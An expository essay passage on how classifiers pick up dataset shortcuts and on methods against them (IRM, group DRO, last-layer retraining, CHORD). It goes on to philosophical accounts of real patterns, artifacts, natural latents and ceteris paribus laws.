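Ten patterns from MultiNLI passed the statistical stage. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. A model therefore does not necessarily use a strong dataset pattern as a shortcut.

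Ravuru and Srivastava also tested 13 patterns of sentiment words in two collections of film reviews, and in the final stage they found that BERT used none of them. They consider this correct, because favourable words make a review favourable. But the result may be partly due to the rule that edits must keep the label. An editor who removes "brilliant" from a favourable review has to leave or add other praise, so even a classifier that only counted favourable words would probably give the same answer.

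The rule about labels therefore determines what can count as a shortcut, and applying it requires knowledge of what entailment or praise is. The language models learned this in their earlier training. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. The system can miss shortcuts that are hard to write as code, such as a topic or a style. Its edits may also change other features, and often remove several patterns at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each.

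The results are harder to interpret without the editing stage. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the statistical stages on a benchmark of human preferences, apologetic refusals predicted the outcome of safety comparisons almost perfectly. Refusing may have been the right response to those requests, but the association alone doesn't establish that.

### Comparing several sources

Researchers often shuffle data before training, which can destroy useful information. The makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, mixed digits by different writers so that the training and test sets would be similar. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) notes that this hides which patterns hold for every writer. The paper proposes keeping data from each source, or "environment", separate and looking for patterns that are equally reliable in all environments.

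They tested the idea on a version of MNIST with coloured digits. The task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest, but they reversed a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape matched its label only 75 per cent of the time. Colour matched the label for 80 per cent of the images in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test environment.

If the two training environments are the same size, a network trained on the pooled pictures can learn that colour is right 85 per cent of the time. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. Shape meets this condition, but colour does not, because the best classifier would give the label indicated by colour a probability of 80 per cent in one environment and 90 per cent in the other.

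In practice, IRM adds a penalty to the training loss. Suppose a network relies on colour with a probability of 85 per cent, which corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. Now multiply its log-odds by a factor w. In an environment where colour is right for a share a of the pictures, the loss changes as w moves away from 1 at the rate

1.73 × (0.85 − a)

This rate is 0.087 in the first environment and −0.087 in the second. They cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training leaves the factor unchanged. IRM's penalty adds up the squares of the rates, which cannot cancel. The network can reduce the penalty by relying less on colour.

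A network trained in the ordinary way classified 17.1 per cent of the pictures in the test environment correctly, and one trained with IRM classified 66.9 per cent correctly. A network given the pictures in grey scored 73.0 per cent.

IRM works only if the core feature's link with the label is the same everywhere and the shortcut's reliability varies between training environments. If two companies both used the selection rule from the second world, their tables would match, and IRM would treat the tag as a stable pattern. The annotators' habits in MultiNLI are a real example of such a shortcut, since they carried over to new types of text. IRM can also reject a useful pattern if its strength varies, as when grass is a good sign of cows in every country but a better one in some than in others.

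In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed invariant risk minimization (IRM) when many features vary between environments, assuming unlimited data from each. They proved that with linear models, IRM finds the right features if there are more environments than dimensions in which the unstable features vary. Otherwise, it relies partly on unstable features.

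Two unstable cues can combine into a rule that looks stable. Suppose a tag correctly indicates whether a picture shows a horse 90 per cent of the time in one source and 80 per cent in another, while a watermark is right 80 per cent of the time in the first and 90 per cent in the second. A rule that only counts how many of the two cues point to a horse, and guesses when they disagree, is equally reliable in both sources. If the cues err independently, the rule is right 85 per cent of the time in each source, so it looks both stable and more accurate than a core feature that is right 75 per cent of the time.

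Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for flexible networks, some rules satisfy IRM almost perfectly and match the ideal rule on the training environments, yet give the same answers as a rule learned by ordinary training on nearly all examples from a sufficiently different environment. The proof shows that such rules exist, but not that training would find one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also describes how several rules can be invariant across all environments, and the one that does best in training may do worse than another elsewhere.

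In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks and gave every method the same amount of tuning. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point in average accuracy.

On the coloured digits, the result depended on which pictures were used to choose each method's settings. When the settings were chosen using held-out pictures from the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8 per cent accuracy across the three possible test environments and ordinary training averaged 52.0 per cent. When they were chosen using pictures from the test environment, IRM averaged 70.2 per cent and ordinary training 58.5 per cent. IRM's advantage in this comparison therefore required information about the environment that was supposed to be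 unknown.

The other six collections are weaker evidence about shortcuts. Their sources differ in drawing style, camera location, the angle of a digit and the like, and the relationship between pictures and labels probably depends little on the source, so a method designed to remove an unstable shortcut may have had little to remove. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every method relies on an untestable assumption about what stays the same, including ordinary training, which works only if the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

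### Naming a suspect

Developers who already suspect a cue can label it. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues divide the training data into groups by label and suspected cue. In the Waterbirds dataset, the groups are the four combinations of bird type and background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which those 56 pictures contribute very little. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), instead minimises the highest group loss.

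This is not enough for a large network, which can memorise all the training pictures, leaving no loss to reduce in any group. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour in CelebA, with gender as the suspected cue, accuracy on the worst group of test pictures was 41.1 per cent with both group DRO and ordinary training. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented the networks from memorising everything, group DRO reached 86.7 per cent and ordinary training 37.8 per cent.

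Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a method that takes less computation. They train a network in the ordinary way, replace its last layer, and train only the new layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent.

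The method works because the network has usually learned the core feature too, but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every land bird on land. In the ordinary test, it was right for only 38.4 per cent of the group it did worst on, but this rose to 94 per cent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Earlier training on ImageNet probably helped this network recognise birds. Networks without earlier training also learned the core feature in most tests, but not when a simple digit perfectly predicted whether the picture below it showed a car or a truck.

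Retraining the last layer has failed elsewhere. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested it on medical data and found that it could improve performance on the worst-performing group but still left models susceptible to spurious correlations. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to BERT with groups based on the patterns they had found, accuracy on MultiNLI fell by 3.4 points without a compensating gain in robustness.

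Group methods also depend on someone correctly choosing which feature to treat as misleading. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the network had to identify the background and the bird was the misleading cue, and got similar results. Nothing in the pictures marks the bird as the core feature. If a developer chose the tag in the horse example, these methods would reduce its influence in both worlds, even though it reliably indicates horses throughout the first world.

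### Finding groups without labels

Kirichenko and colleagues observed that methods that train without group labels often still use them to choose settings. Some newer methods try to find the groups automatically, so they need another way to decide which examples are exceptions to a shortcut.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use the order in which networks learn features to tell shortcuts from core features. They train one network with extra weight on the examples it already finds easy, so that it concentrates on the shortcut. They then train a second network and combine its output with the first one's predictions, to push it to learn what the first one missed. They use the two networks' losses to score how difficult the shortcut and the core feature are in each example, and choose a subset of the data based on these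 scores. On Waterbirds, ordinary training on a 10 per cent subset chosen this way gave a worst-group accuracy 11.33 points higher than ordinary training on the full dataset.

This works only if networks learn the shortcut first. In the model that Fazla and Hashemi analyse, the condition is

β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is the share of examples that follow the shortcut. If α is 0.95, the shortcut has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. If α is 0.75, it has to be twice as strong. The assumption would probably fail for Marty and colleagues' digits with watermarks, where shape was the easier feature to learn, so a method that distrusts whatever comes first could treat shape as the shortcut.

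Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, assume instead that most but not all examples in each class follow the shortcut. Their method, CHORD, represents the same pictures with several networks and, in each representation, finds the pictures that lie closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of their own. In the network it is correcting, it then shrinks the features that separate these pictures from the rest of their class. CHORD treats the pictures that move back towards their own class as likely exceptions to the shortcut, and gives them extra weight when it retrains the last layer.

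The table compares the results with figures that Kirichenko and colleagues report for the other methods. All numbers are percentages.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
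| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| CHORD | None | 93.1 | 95.5 | 89.1 | 90.8 |

CHORD does as well as methods that use group labels, but it still relies on outside information. For CelebA, six of its descriptions come from networks trained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced the unusual pictures those networks had selected with random ones, accuracy on the worst group fell from 89.1 to 75.3 per cent. CHORD also retrains the last layer on the validation pictures. In Waterbirds, these include many more birds on the unusual background than the training pictures do, because the people who built the dataset had already decided that the background should not matter.

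The assumption about majorities and minorities can also fail. A picture may be unusual for its class because it shows a rare breed or because somebody labelled it wrongly. If annotators had labelled a few bales of hay as cows, a method that gives unusual pictures extra weight could reinforce the mistake. CHORD's second step should filter out some of these pictures, but it doesn't have the correct labels to check against.

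Li and colleagues also swapped the roles of hair colour and gender in CelebA. When the task was to recognise hair colour, CHORD raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.2 to 89.1 per cent. When the task was to recognise gender, with hair colour as the misleading cue, accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.0 per cent. Either attribute could therefore be the core feature in the same portraits, and the researchers decided which one it was by choosing the labels.

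## In what sense, if any, is an artifact a real pattern?

In the CelebA portraits, hair colour was the core feature in one experiment and the misleading cue in the next, because the researchers changed the task. If people decide which pattern counts as a mistake, that pattern might still be real. Philosophers have proposed several conditions that a real pattern must meet. We can test three artifacts from earlier sections against these conditions: the photographer's tag on the horse pictures, the negation words associated with contradictions in SNLI, and raters' preference for longer answers.

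All three artifacts meet Dennett's compression criterion, which counts anything that shortens the description of some data as a real pattern in them. The tag saves 531 bits on 1,000 labels, a "no" in the hypothesis makes contradiction more likely, and a term for length shortens the record of raters' choices. Counting bits settles whether an artifact does this, so anyone who wants to exclude artifacts has to change the criterion. The criterion is also open to dispute on other grounds. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science undermines the traditional justification for real patterns, which treats high-level models as compressed descriptions of fine-grained behaviour.

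### Patterns that add nothing

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross kept Dennett's requirement that a real pattern support predictions, which they call projectibility. They added that it must not be redundant, meaning that a full reconstruction of the data would need it. Their formal version uses "logical depth", the number of steps that the shortest program for a string takes to print it. In this version, a real pattern carries information about some data in a form with less logical depth than the bit map, and no other real pattern of lower depth is enough to calculate those data.

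Suñé and Martínez (2019), in *Real patterns and indispensability*, restate this definition in terms of Kolmogorov complexity and show that it counts redundant patterns as real. They join three random 200-megabyte strings, A1, A2 and A3, to make A. The dataset D is two copies of A, so it is 1,200 megabytes long but compresses to about 600. Another string, Q, is A1 followed by 200 megabytes of random digits unrelated to D.

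| String | Length in megabytes | Megabytes still needed to produce D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | Almost none |
| A1 | 200 | 400 |
| Q | 400 | 400 |

Half of Q is padding, and Q carries no more information about D than A1 does. But it meets the 2007 definition, because no string shorter than Q can produce all of D.

To repair the definition, Suñé and Martínez use conditional complexity. K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that prints D when it has P as an input. A pattern Q is dispensable for D if there is a simpler pattern P such that

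K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P)

Q is dispensable if adding it saves nothing once P is available. A1 makes the padded string dispensable. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset for which it is not dispensable.

This definition removes padding, but it does not obviously remove artifacts. In the horse example, shape and tag together gave a shorter code than shape alone, so shape does not make the tag dispensable. A list of the answers that a perfect reader would give does not make the negation words dispensable either. Someone with that list would learn nothing more about the labels from the word "nobody", but only a simpler pattern can make another one dispensable, and that list takes far more bits than a list of which hypotheses contain a rare word. Nor does quality make length dispensable, since length helps to predict choices that quality alone gets wrong.

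Suñé and Martínez concede that, under their definition, anyone can make a random string a real pattern by copying it twice and calling the result a dataset. They reply that definitions of this kind are interesting only for "bona fide" datasets, which come from the world through actual research, and they leave a fuller account of "bona fide" to others.

The horse photographs and SNLI's sentences came from the world, but some research datasets are close to the contrived case. When GPT-4 wrote hypotheses from the SNLI instructions, "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of them. If a dataset is bona fide whenever it comes from real research, all three artifacts remain real patterns. If it must also represent its target population fairly, all three may fail to qualify as real patterns, but we would then be excluding them based on knowledge of the population rather than compression.

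### Projection and triangulation

The three artifacts are also projectible. The tag rule predicts new pictures from the same collection, and a preference for length predicts further choices by the same raters. The clues in SNLI-style hypotheses apply more widely, since in MultiNLI they carried over to unfamiliar kinds of text. Requiring projectibility does exclude chance patterns, such as a 7 in the file name that happens to match ten labels.

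Ladyman proposes a stronger condition in *Patterns All The Way Up*. He argues that scientists accept an object as real when different kinds of measurement, at different scales and in different domains, point to it. He calls this triangulation. Henri Poincaré accepted that atoms were real after Jean Perrin obtained matching values for the number of atoms from quite different processes. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain fossils and large-scale geology, and accepted them after studying magnetism on the ocean floor.

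By this standard, Dennett's main example, the Game of Life, is unusually weak. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and shapes called gliders travel across it. Ladyman points out that people can identify a glider only in data about the cells, whereas they can identify temperature, for instance, in many contexts.

Triangulation is a more useful test of the tag. A vet's records or a recording of hoofbeats could confirm that a picture shows a horse, but neither would reveal a link between horses in general and a line of text. Invoices and the photographer's website could confirm that one person took most of the horse pictures and printed a name on them. Triangulation would therefore count against the tag as a sign of horses but support it as a sign of the photographer.

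Negation words are a similar case. Interviews with SNLI's workers could confirm that they added "not" to save time, while an analysis of what the sentences mean would show that many contradictions need no negation. Length is a mixed case, since checks on whether longer answers are more complete might support only part of the raters' preference for them.

The method works only if the measurements do not share the artifact. A vision model and a language model, for example, may both link polar bears too closely with snow.

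### Can a bogus pattern compress the data best?

McAllister argues that no condition can separate real patterns from bogus ones. He starts from the fact that any dataset E is the sum of a pattern and a remainder, in infinitely many ways:

E = A + R_A = B + R_B = C + R_C …

Scientists often use several of these divisions at once. Sea level is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies. It is also 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end because of tides, currents, weather and other such factors. An oceanographer studying one of these patterns treats the others as part of the remainder.

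McAllister argues that if only some patterns correspond to structures in the world, the data must show some difference between those patterns and the rest. According to him, we cannot draw the line by assuming which structures exist, since patterns are our only evidence about that, or by a human choice, such as accepting only patterns with less than 10 per cent noise. He thinks Ladyman and Ross break both rules, because their definition presupposes physics by referring to what a physically possible device could compute, and because it accepts only the most economical pattern in a dataset without a reason to think that the others have no cause.

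McAllister argues against using compression to identify real patterns, because rearranging the noise can make a bogus pattern compress the data better than a real one. Suppose, for example, that some structure in the world produces a repeating 01 pattern and that nothing produces a repeating 0011 pattern. As in Gładziejewski's example, describing a string takes one bit for each digit of the repeated unit and one bit for each error.

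| Data | Cost using 01 | Cost using 0011 |
|---|---|---|
| 1101 0100 0101 0101 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| 0011 0011 0011 0101 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

In the first row, other causes flip two digits. In the second, the structure still produces 01, but different causes flip six digits, and the bogus pattern now gives the shorter description. McAllister concludes that compression depends too much on the noise to show which patterns have causes.

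Something similar can happen in practice. In the previous section's second imaginary world, tags had nothing to do with horses until the company selected its pictures. After that, the tag compressed the labels well.

McAllister's opponents can reply that the new causes have to be very special. If six of the sixteen digits were flipped at random, the chance that all six would fall in places where the two patterns disagree is only 1 in 286, and in a long string this would practically never happen. Causes that flip just the right digits have a regularity of their own. Together with the original structure, they produce 0011, so that pattern now has a cause. McAllister could accept this, since he believes that every pattern has a cause, but his example would then no longer show that compression can favour a pattern without one.

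He objects to projectibility because every pattern reappears in new data with some noise, so calling a pattern nonprojectible only means that the noise has passed an arbitrary level. But chance is not an arbitrary level. When the tag rule is right for only half of the new pictures, it saves no bits, however anyone resets its probabilities, and it fails Dennett's standard, which requires only that predictions be better than chance.

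McAllister also argues that because the world causes the whole of a dataset, some set of causes must be responsible for each component, so every pattern is evidence of some structure. The step from the whole to each component is doubtful. Someone could toss a coin 1,000 times and write the horse labels as the sum of the results and a remainder. The labels would have been the same if the coin had landed differently, so it is hard to see how the sequence of tosses could be evidence about what produced the labels.

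For artifacts, however, McAllister's conclusion seems right. He describes how astronomers studying starlight ignored the lines that atmospheric ozone adds to a spectrum. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines in old spectra to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. The tag, the negation words and the preference for length also have causes that someone could study. The weakness of McAllister's view is that it gives the same status to a chance match with a file name, although only the artifacts help predict the next item from the same source.

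### Data and phenomena

Bogen and Woodward's distinction between data and phenomena helps explain how an artifact can be both real and misleading. In *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), data are observable records, such as bubble-chamber photographs or reaction times. Phenomena are stable features of the world, such as the decay of the proton, which theories explain and which people usually cannot observe directly. Woodward notes in *Data and Phenomena* (1989) that many causes of a piece of data are peculiar to one experimental arrangement or detector.

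A tagged photograph is data in this sense. The horse, the light, the camera and the photographer's habit all contributed to it, and an account of what horses look like does not have to explain the tag. But the distinction does not make the tag unreal, and the workers' habits may be a phenomenon too. They recurred in SNLI and MultiNLI, which used different premises, and a psychologist could try to explain them.

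McAllister had already attacked this account in 1997, in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*. Bogen and Woodward hold that stipulation does not determine which phenomena exist. McAllister objected that if phenomena correspond to patterns in data, somebody has to stipulate which of the countless patterns count as phenomena. Brading replies in *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism* that scientific realists need not reject every plural ontology from the start, and can look for versions of realism that allow some.

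Another possible reply is that researchers can use more than a single dataset to identify phenomena. Von Osten and Pfungst both saw Hans tap the right numbers. Pfungst found out why by changing what the horse could see and what the questioner knew. He could not have learned this from the original record, however he divided it into pattern and noise.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The tag was easy to recognise as an artifact once someone noticed it. Other predictive patterns mean nothing to people. An adversarial example is an input, such as a picture, that someone has changed very slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed such errors to real regularities in the data, whereas many researchers had regarded them as accidents of training.

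In their definitions, a feature f turns a picture x into a number, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data, and the label y is 1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an opponent has made the most harmful small change δ to every picture:

Useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

Robustly useful: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

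Suppose that pictures had 256 brightness levels, and that every second pixel were one level lighter than usual in dog pictures and one level darker in cat pictures. This feature would be useful, because it would identify the animal perfectly, but it would not be robust, because an opponent could reverse it by changing those pixels by two levels, which nobody would notice.

To test whether ordinary pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label for each training picture. They changed the picture slightly until a trained network gave it the new label, then saved it with that label. To a person, the result might look like a dog wrongly labeled "cat", for example. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on ordinary pictures with the correct labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CIFAR-10 and on a restricted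 version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, each class given another class's label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strictest test. A network that relied on visible shape would have learned to call dogs cats, and would have got the ordinary test pictures wrong. The networks must have learned from the tiny changes.

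In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network to resist adversarial changes, then built training images that contained, as nearly as possible, only the features this network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy and considerable resistance to adversarial changes. When they built the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance.

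The patterns predict held-out pictures, so they are not accidents of a small sample. But the test pictures came from the same collections, so these results do not show whether the patterns are more like elephant skin or more like the tag. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) allows for both, separating fragile features that are entangled with visible ones from those that respond to artifacts in the dataset.

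The definition also admits some odd cases. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, points out that combining a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one produces a useful, fragile feature. Such a feature resembles the padded string that Suñé and Martínez wanted to exclude. Ilyas and colleagues reply that such features cannot explain their results, because networks trained on them would have failed on ordinary pictures.

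Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, in effect ran a triangulation test. They built datasets that contained only robust or only non-robust features and used four learning methods on each, three of which learn without labels. They then measured how much of the accuracy from ordinary pictures each method kept. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small pictures, robust features kept 88 per cent of that accuracy in ordinary training with labels and 86 per cent with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. Non-robust features kept 65 per cent with labels and 14 per cent with the diffusion model. Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning that they are useful for one way of learning and not for others.

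The comparison favours training with labels, because Li and colleagues extracted the features from networks trained that way. Other methods may have their own fragile features. The test also varies only the learning method. All four methods could use a photographer's tag if it were in the pictures, so agreement between them helps rule out artifacts of a method but not artifacts of a collection.

### An artifact of what?

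A pattern can be a systematic product of the world and the instrument together, rather than a feature of the intended subject or random noise. The pitch of a train's horn falls as the train passes, and a naive listener might conclude that the horn had changed. Meteorologists use this effect, the Doppler shift, to measure how fast rain is moving. The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. When someone approximates a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots by about 9 per cent of the jump, however many waves they add. The overshoot helps locate the jump but exaggerates its height.

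Such artifacts become usable once people know where they come from. In the reward model example, a developer who knew how much raters add for length, and saw no value in the extra words, could subtract that amount and compare the answers on quality alone. Gururangan and colleagues used the clues in SNLI to sort test pairs into easy and hard ones.

This suggests that an artifact is a real pattern of one thing and becomes an error when someone takes it for a pattern of another:

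| Artifact | A real pattern of | An error about |
|---|---|---|
| Tag on horse pictures | One photographer's pictures | Horses |
| Negation words in SNLI | How workers wrote under their instructions | What makes two sentences contradict each other |
| Taste for length | What these raters choose | The quality of answers |
| Blue band around aeroplanes | How researchers padded the photographs | Aeroplanes |

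The sentence "tagged pictures from this photographer usually show horses" is true and supports predictions about the photographer's next pictures, but it is false without the words "from this photographer". This reading keeps the correct part of McAllister's view, that every artifact is evidence of something, and still lets us treat a lucky match with a file name as an accident. It also fits the results of triangulation.

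This reading requires someone to find out what an artifact is a pattern of, which may not be possible from the data alone. The same table of tags and horses could reflect how stables label their pictures or how a company selected them. Some cases are mixed. The negation words partly reflect ordinary English, because people often contradict each other by saying "no". And if developers only want to predict what their raters will choose, the preference for length is not an error.

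### Natural latents

It would be convenient to have a test that found the right patterns from the structure of the data alone. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concepts must have a counterpart in another's. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Suppose the data have two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

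Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero, or nearly so

Mediation means that once Λ is known, one part of the data gives no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Two separate regions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so measuring either region is enough to find it. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region give no further information about those in the other.

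Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that Bob could use to explain how the two parts, X₁ and X₂, are connected. The information the parts share has to pass through Bob's latent, and Alice's latent consists of information that both parts contain. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents are guaranteed to be such a function. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's latent has to be recoverable from each of them.

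Whether these conditions exclude an artifact depends on how we divide the data into parts. If the parts are patches of one photograph, the tag fails the redundancy condition because it appears only in the corner. The traces of a hospital in an X-ray come much closer to meeting the condition, since in the pneumonia study most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source. A natural latent contains everything redundant across the parts, so any natural latent over such regions would have to include the hospital's identity.

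An annotator's habit can also be a natural latent. For two random halves of SNLI, Λ could be whether workers tend to use "sleeping" in contradictions. With the habit, 88 per cent of the hypotheses containing the word are contradictions, compared with a third without it. If each half has 100 such hypotheses, the chance of drawing the wrong conclusion about Λ from either half is below one in 100 million, so Λ is redundant. If workers wrote their sentences independently apart from this habit, Λ is also a mediator, and therefore a natural latent over the two halves. The same reasoning applies to a preference for length in two batches of choices by the same raters.

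To exclude the habit, one part would have to come from people who do not share it. The forum post *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* shows that when data is pooled from several sources, the redundancy error in the pool is at least the average of the errors in the sources, weighted by their shares. Suppose the tag marks horses perfectly in one source and is unrelated to them in another, and divide each picture into the corner with the tag and the rest. Either part is enough to tell whether there is a horse in the first source, but in the second the corner leaves a full bit of uncertainty. If the second source supplies a tenth of the pool, the error is at least 0.1 bits. If it supplies a thousandth, the lower limit is only 0.001 bits, which could easily be mistaken for a harmless approximation.

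The guarantee also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the data. According to a discussion under the forum version of *Natural Latents*, the result has not been shown to hold when they agree only approximately, although partial workarounds exist. A person who has seen horses in many places and a network trained on the photographer's pictures disagree about how often a tag means a horse, so the theorem does not guarantee translation between them. The theorem does apply to two networks that have learned the same statistics from the same pictures, and in that case it covers any artifact that is natural in that collection.

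## Can a pattern be real only within a domain?

Like the rule that tagged pictures show horses, many accepted scientific laws hold only under certain conditions. According to Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at a constant temperature doubles its pressure. Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, states the law on the condition that density and pressure are not too high. Physicists still accept Boyle's law even though it fails in highly compressed gases, so failure outside some range doesn't by itself make a pattern unreal.

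### Gases and light rays

Boyle's law fits a model in which molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. Real molecules do take up room. If they make a share f of the container unavailable, a simple correction to the pressure is

P = P_ideal / (1 − f)

When f is 0.1 per cent, the correction is also about 0.1 per cent, too small to matter for most purposes. Squeezing the same gas into a hundredth of the space raises f to 10 per cent, and the pressure is then about 11 per cent higher than Boyle's law predicts. Fuller corrections also include the attraction between molecules, which lowers the pressure. The law also fails at the other extreme because, as Ladyman points out, a few particles in a vast volume are nothing like an ideal gas. The kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of moving particles, still applies where the gas laws break down.

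Ray optics treats light as travelling in straight lines, which works when the wavelength is small compared with the objects in its path. Light of wavelength λ that passes through a gap of width w spreads by an angle of roughly λ/w. For green light, with a wavelength of about 0.0005 millimetres, a gap of 10 millimetres spreads the beam by only about 0.05 millimetres over a metre, while a gap of 0.01 millimetres spreads it by about 50 millimetres. The formula comes from wave optics, so physicists can use wave optics to work out where ray optics is safe to use.

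Ladyman thinks all lawlike structure in actual systems depends on domain and scale. A model pendulum swings regularly forever, but a real one does so only approximately and for a limited time. Even the most successful theories do not hold in all domains at all scales. Ladyman does not conclude that their patterns are unreal or that people can choose domains as they like. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell allowed any body to count as a particle if the distances between its parts don't matter for the investigation, so a planet can be a particle for some purposes. But classical mechanics is useless for describing electrons, whatever anyone's purposes are.

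A biased sample can reveal a pattern of this limited kind. Suppose someone boils water in 1,000 kitchens near sea level and finds that it always boils at about 100°C. The rule fails at 3,000 metres, where water boils at about 90°C. Franklin and Robertson, in *Emerging into the Rainforest*, still use the boiling of water at 100°C "under usual background conditions" as an example of a lawlike dependency. The kitchens were an unrepresentative sample, as the horse photographs were, but the rule is ordinary physics that holds within a limited range. A pattern found in a biased sample is therefore not necessarily an artifact.

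### Other things being equal

A ceteris paribus regularity, from the Latin for "other things being equal", holds only under certain background conditions. One of Strevens's examples is that printing money causes inflation, but it may not if people hide the new notes in their mattresses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes a dilemma for laws that hold only when other things are equal. The law that printing money causes inflation is false as a claim about every case. Adding "unless something interferes" protects it from counterexamples, but if the only sign of interference is that prices did not rise, the law amounts to "printing money causes inflation unless it doesn't", which is trivially true. The philosopher Marc Lange illustrates the danger with a runner who claims to be able to run a mile in four minutes and, after each failure, adds another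 exception, such as "except on this track" or "except on sunny Tuesdays in March".

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, accepts that most scientific explanations use laws that are false when read literally. For example, Snell's law gives the angle at which light bends as it passes from one material into another, but it holds only in materials whose optical properties are the same in every direction, and in most materials they are not. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) are more sceptical about ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") laws, and suggest that the phrase merely points to more respectable claims.

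In 1995 Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey tried to separate genuine exceptions from excuses. They compared a ceteris paribus clause to a cheque, because anyone who asserts a law with such a clause promises to explain each exception by some factor for which there is independent evidence. If prices stay level after a government prints money, an economist keeps the promise by finding the notes in mattresses, but not by inferring interference from the level prices alone.

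This rules out the runner's excuses, but it also accepts too many rules as laws. John Earman and John Roberts gave the example of a supposed law that spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. Whenever a sphere does not conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and a chemist can examine that structure independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerhard Schurz showed that even "if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo" would count as a true ceteris paribus law. The rule that a tag means a horse would also pass, because when a tagged picture shows no horse, the photographer can explain what was in front of the camera.

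Being round does not make anything conduct electricity, and Pietroski and Rey's conditions don't require it to. Strevens does require a connection, because he takes a causal law to be about a particular mechanism by which one thing brings about another. On his account, "ceteris paribus" limits the law to cases where nothing blocks or undoes the mechanism's effect. Which cases those are depends on facts about the mechanism, so scientists can state a law correctly without knowing its exact domain.

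### Machines and interventions

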